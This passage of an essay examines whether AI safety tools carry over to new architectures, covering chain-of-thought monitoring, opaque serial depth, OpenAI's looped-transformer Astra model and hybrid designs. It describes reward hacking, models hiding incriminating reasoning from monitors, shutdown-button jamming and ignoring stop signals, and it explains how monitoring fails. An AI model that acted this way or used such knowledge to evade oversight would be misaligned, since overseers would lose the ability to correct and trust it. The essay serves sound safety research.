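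The agent would soon learn about people, because it would have to predict them to work among them. Its world model would come to include promises, embarrassment and authority. But knowing a norm would not make the agent follow it, just as a confidence trickster understands his victims' norms without following them. The order of learning also matters, because a language model has a concept of a supervisor before its developers start training it to defer, whereas Byrnes's agent would start receiving rewards before it had one.

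Byrnes probably overstates the contrast. Developers now train language models with a lot of reinforcement learning, and the models in the reward-hacking experiments exploited faulty tests despite their training on text. Some of the protection that imitation provides may therefore disappear without any change of architecture.

Methods that act on the reward would be easier to carry over. Hudson's corrigibility transformation needs a reward and a way to predict it, and Byrnes's brain-like agent would have both. But the transformation also needs an agent that cares only about the reward for its current action, and a brain-like learner would tend to form lasting desires. Nobody has tried the transformation on such a learner.

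The reward function is the main thing to build anew. Byrnes complains that researchers have always been more interested in how to maximise reward functions than in what those functions should reward. Existing ideas include rewarding curiosity, adding smaller rewards that guide learning, and inferring a reward from someone's behaviour. He wants dozens more, and rates this work four stars out of five as a research priority, or five when it focuses on alignment. He also wants researchers to learn how the brain's reward system produces human social instincts, which programmers might then imitate.

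### Tools for reading internals

Probes and similar tools examine activations, so they might work on any neural network but would be useless on a symbolic program, though researchers might not need them if they could read the program. If Byrnes's agent learned its world model with neural networks, researchers could at least start with their existing tools.

Byrnes gives four reasons not to rely on this. Some of what the agent learns may have no clear description, like the habits of a charismatic salesperson. There would also be millions of entries to examine. Gao and colleagues needed a day for one simple circuit, and at that rate one person would need about 4,000 working years to examine a million entries. The entries would also keep changing. Finally, a company that paused its agent to examine it again would lose business to a less careful one.

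Byrnes concludes that it doesn't matter whether a brain-like world model would be easier to read than a language model, because the same four problems would remain. This seems too strong. If each entry took a minute instead of a day, 100 people could examine a million of them in about a month. The entries would still change in the meantime, but a team that fast could focus on those that had changed most.

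### Why readable reasoning depends on words

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, often another language model, can read this text for signs that the agent intends to misbehave. If the delivery agent planned to jam its shutdown button, the plan might appear there before the agent acted. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading the chain of thought was substantially more effective than watching only actions and final answers in almost every setting tested.

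Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why monitoring a model's chain of thought works. A transformer passes information from its earlier layers to its later ones, and it can send a result back to the start only by writing it down and reading it again. Reasoning that takes more steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the text. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing out the working for a hard maths problem. People can usually understand the text because the model learned to use words from human writing. But the model may leave out whatever would incriminate it, and some harmful acts need so little reasoning that it may not have to write any down.

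Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. More reinforcement learning could make that reasoning drift away from ordinary language. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, it may stop reflecting how the model decides. Rewarding good-looking answers could have a similar effect, because the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answers. A new architecture could also let the model reason at length without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers consider monitorability before adopting such an architecture, and publish their decision if they deploy the model.

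Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation a system can do without an intermediate step that people can interpret. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

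depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ w⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17).

L is the number of layers, w is how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. It stays at 5,160 however much the model writes, because people can read every token. If the model ran all its layers twice before writing each token, the depth would be 10,320. If it reasoned for 1,000 steps without words, the depth would be 5.16 million. Redwood Research found no open model that writes out its chain of thought and has a depth above 17,000.

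Developers can calculate this figure before they train a model, so they could use it to choose between architectures. But it doesn't measure how well people can understand the text, which later training may make harder to read. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that monitoring will work.

### GPT-6 Astra

The issue became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the model is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Some studies have found that looped transformers match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have a strong reason to copy the design. Several experts Kahn mentions worried more about this precedent than about Astra itself.

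OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) said that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes the company's fuller safety report, which calls the decrease "substantial". Astra also had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought. In March, OpenAI had found that leading models had little such control, and welcomed this in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

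OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a fall in flags is harder to interpret when the model's reasoning reveals less. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check alignment beyond the chain of thought.

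Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the architecture contributed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

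In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported evidence for both views. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, but so did better prediction of ordinary text. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Keeping the present architecture would therefore not be enough to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring.

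### Carrying readable reasoning to other systems

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) comes closest to an experiment on whether a safety property survives a change of architecture. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which refines many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. The paper compares its opaque serial depth with that of Gemma, an ordinary language model, and concludes that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of a normal chain of thought. It adds that future models that reason without words may lose that transparency. Both models are neural networks that produce text, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen outside deep learning.

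Training may be able to restore some lost readability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this as mutual information:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning),

where H is the uncertainty about the output, before and after reading the reasoning. If a model is equally likely to approve or reject a request, and its reasoning always reveals which, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the reasoning reveals nothing, it is 0. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor. It still requires a model that reasons in words.

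Byrnes's agent could plan without putting its reasoning into words. It would plan with an unlabelled world model, though it might also talk to itself, as people do. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), arguing that an AI is safe on the basis of its chain of thought requires either that the AI keep resembling a language model or that another model translate its reasoning into text. Building a translator for Byrnes's agent would be a new and difficult project. Redwood Research doesn't count text as readable if training has pushed a model to encode its hidden states in the text, because the words may no longer have their usual meanings.

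### Hybrids

Developers could try to preserve the knowledge in a language model by combining the model with a system that has stronger guarantees. The combined system might also have the language model's faults, depending on what developers use the model for.

Proposing programs is the safest use of a language model, because a trusted checker can reject any program that lacks a valid proof, as in ARIA's programme. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification. If the specification requires a delivery controller to stop within one second of a signal, the model could write a controller that stops in time but deletes its log first, and the proof would still be valid.

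If the language model also writes the specification, its misunderstandings can more easily get through verification. An operator might say that a robot must stop when its supervisor asks, and the model might translate this as "when the radio signal arrives, stop the motors within one second". A verifier could then prove that the robot meets the specification, even though the robot ignores the supervisor's spoken requests. People can find this mistake more easily in one line of text than in a network's weights, but a specification for a whole agent would be much longer.

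A language model could also supply concepts. It might fill the reward slot in Byrnes's agent by scoring how corrigible each action is. Potham and Harms warn that language models associate the word "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning, balancing different people's interests and long-term planning, which distract from the intended meaning, so they use an invented word, "anapartistic", and define it through their stories. A model that relied on the usual associations might give a high score to the agent that donated the canned food, and Byrnes's agent would then learn to be charitable when it should be obedient. Byrnes's agent would also have an incentive to look for other actions that the model scored too highly.

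Harms suggests in *CAST* that methods that learn from data may be significantly more robust than methods that rely heavily on a formal analysis like his. The failure of his own formula supports this view, since the formula relied on a single definition, while a language model has at least been trained on many different accounts of deference.

Faults can also spread through training data. In distillation, developers train one model on another's output. Redwood Research warns that a model with readable reasoning could inherit some of the dangers of a less readable model it was distilled from, and suggests that companies disclose such distillation.

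A symbolic learner trained on a language model's examples would face the same risk. Suppose the language model tends to ignore requests to stop when a task is nearly finished. The learner might pick up the rule "if the task is 90% complete, ignore the stop signal". It would then have the same fault, but in the form of a rule that a programmer could read and delete.
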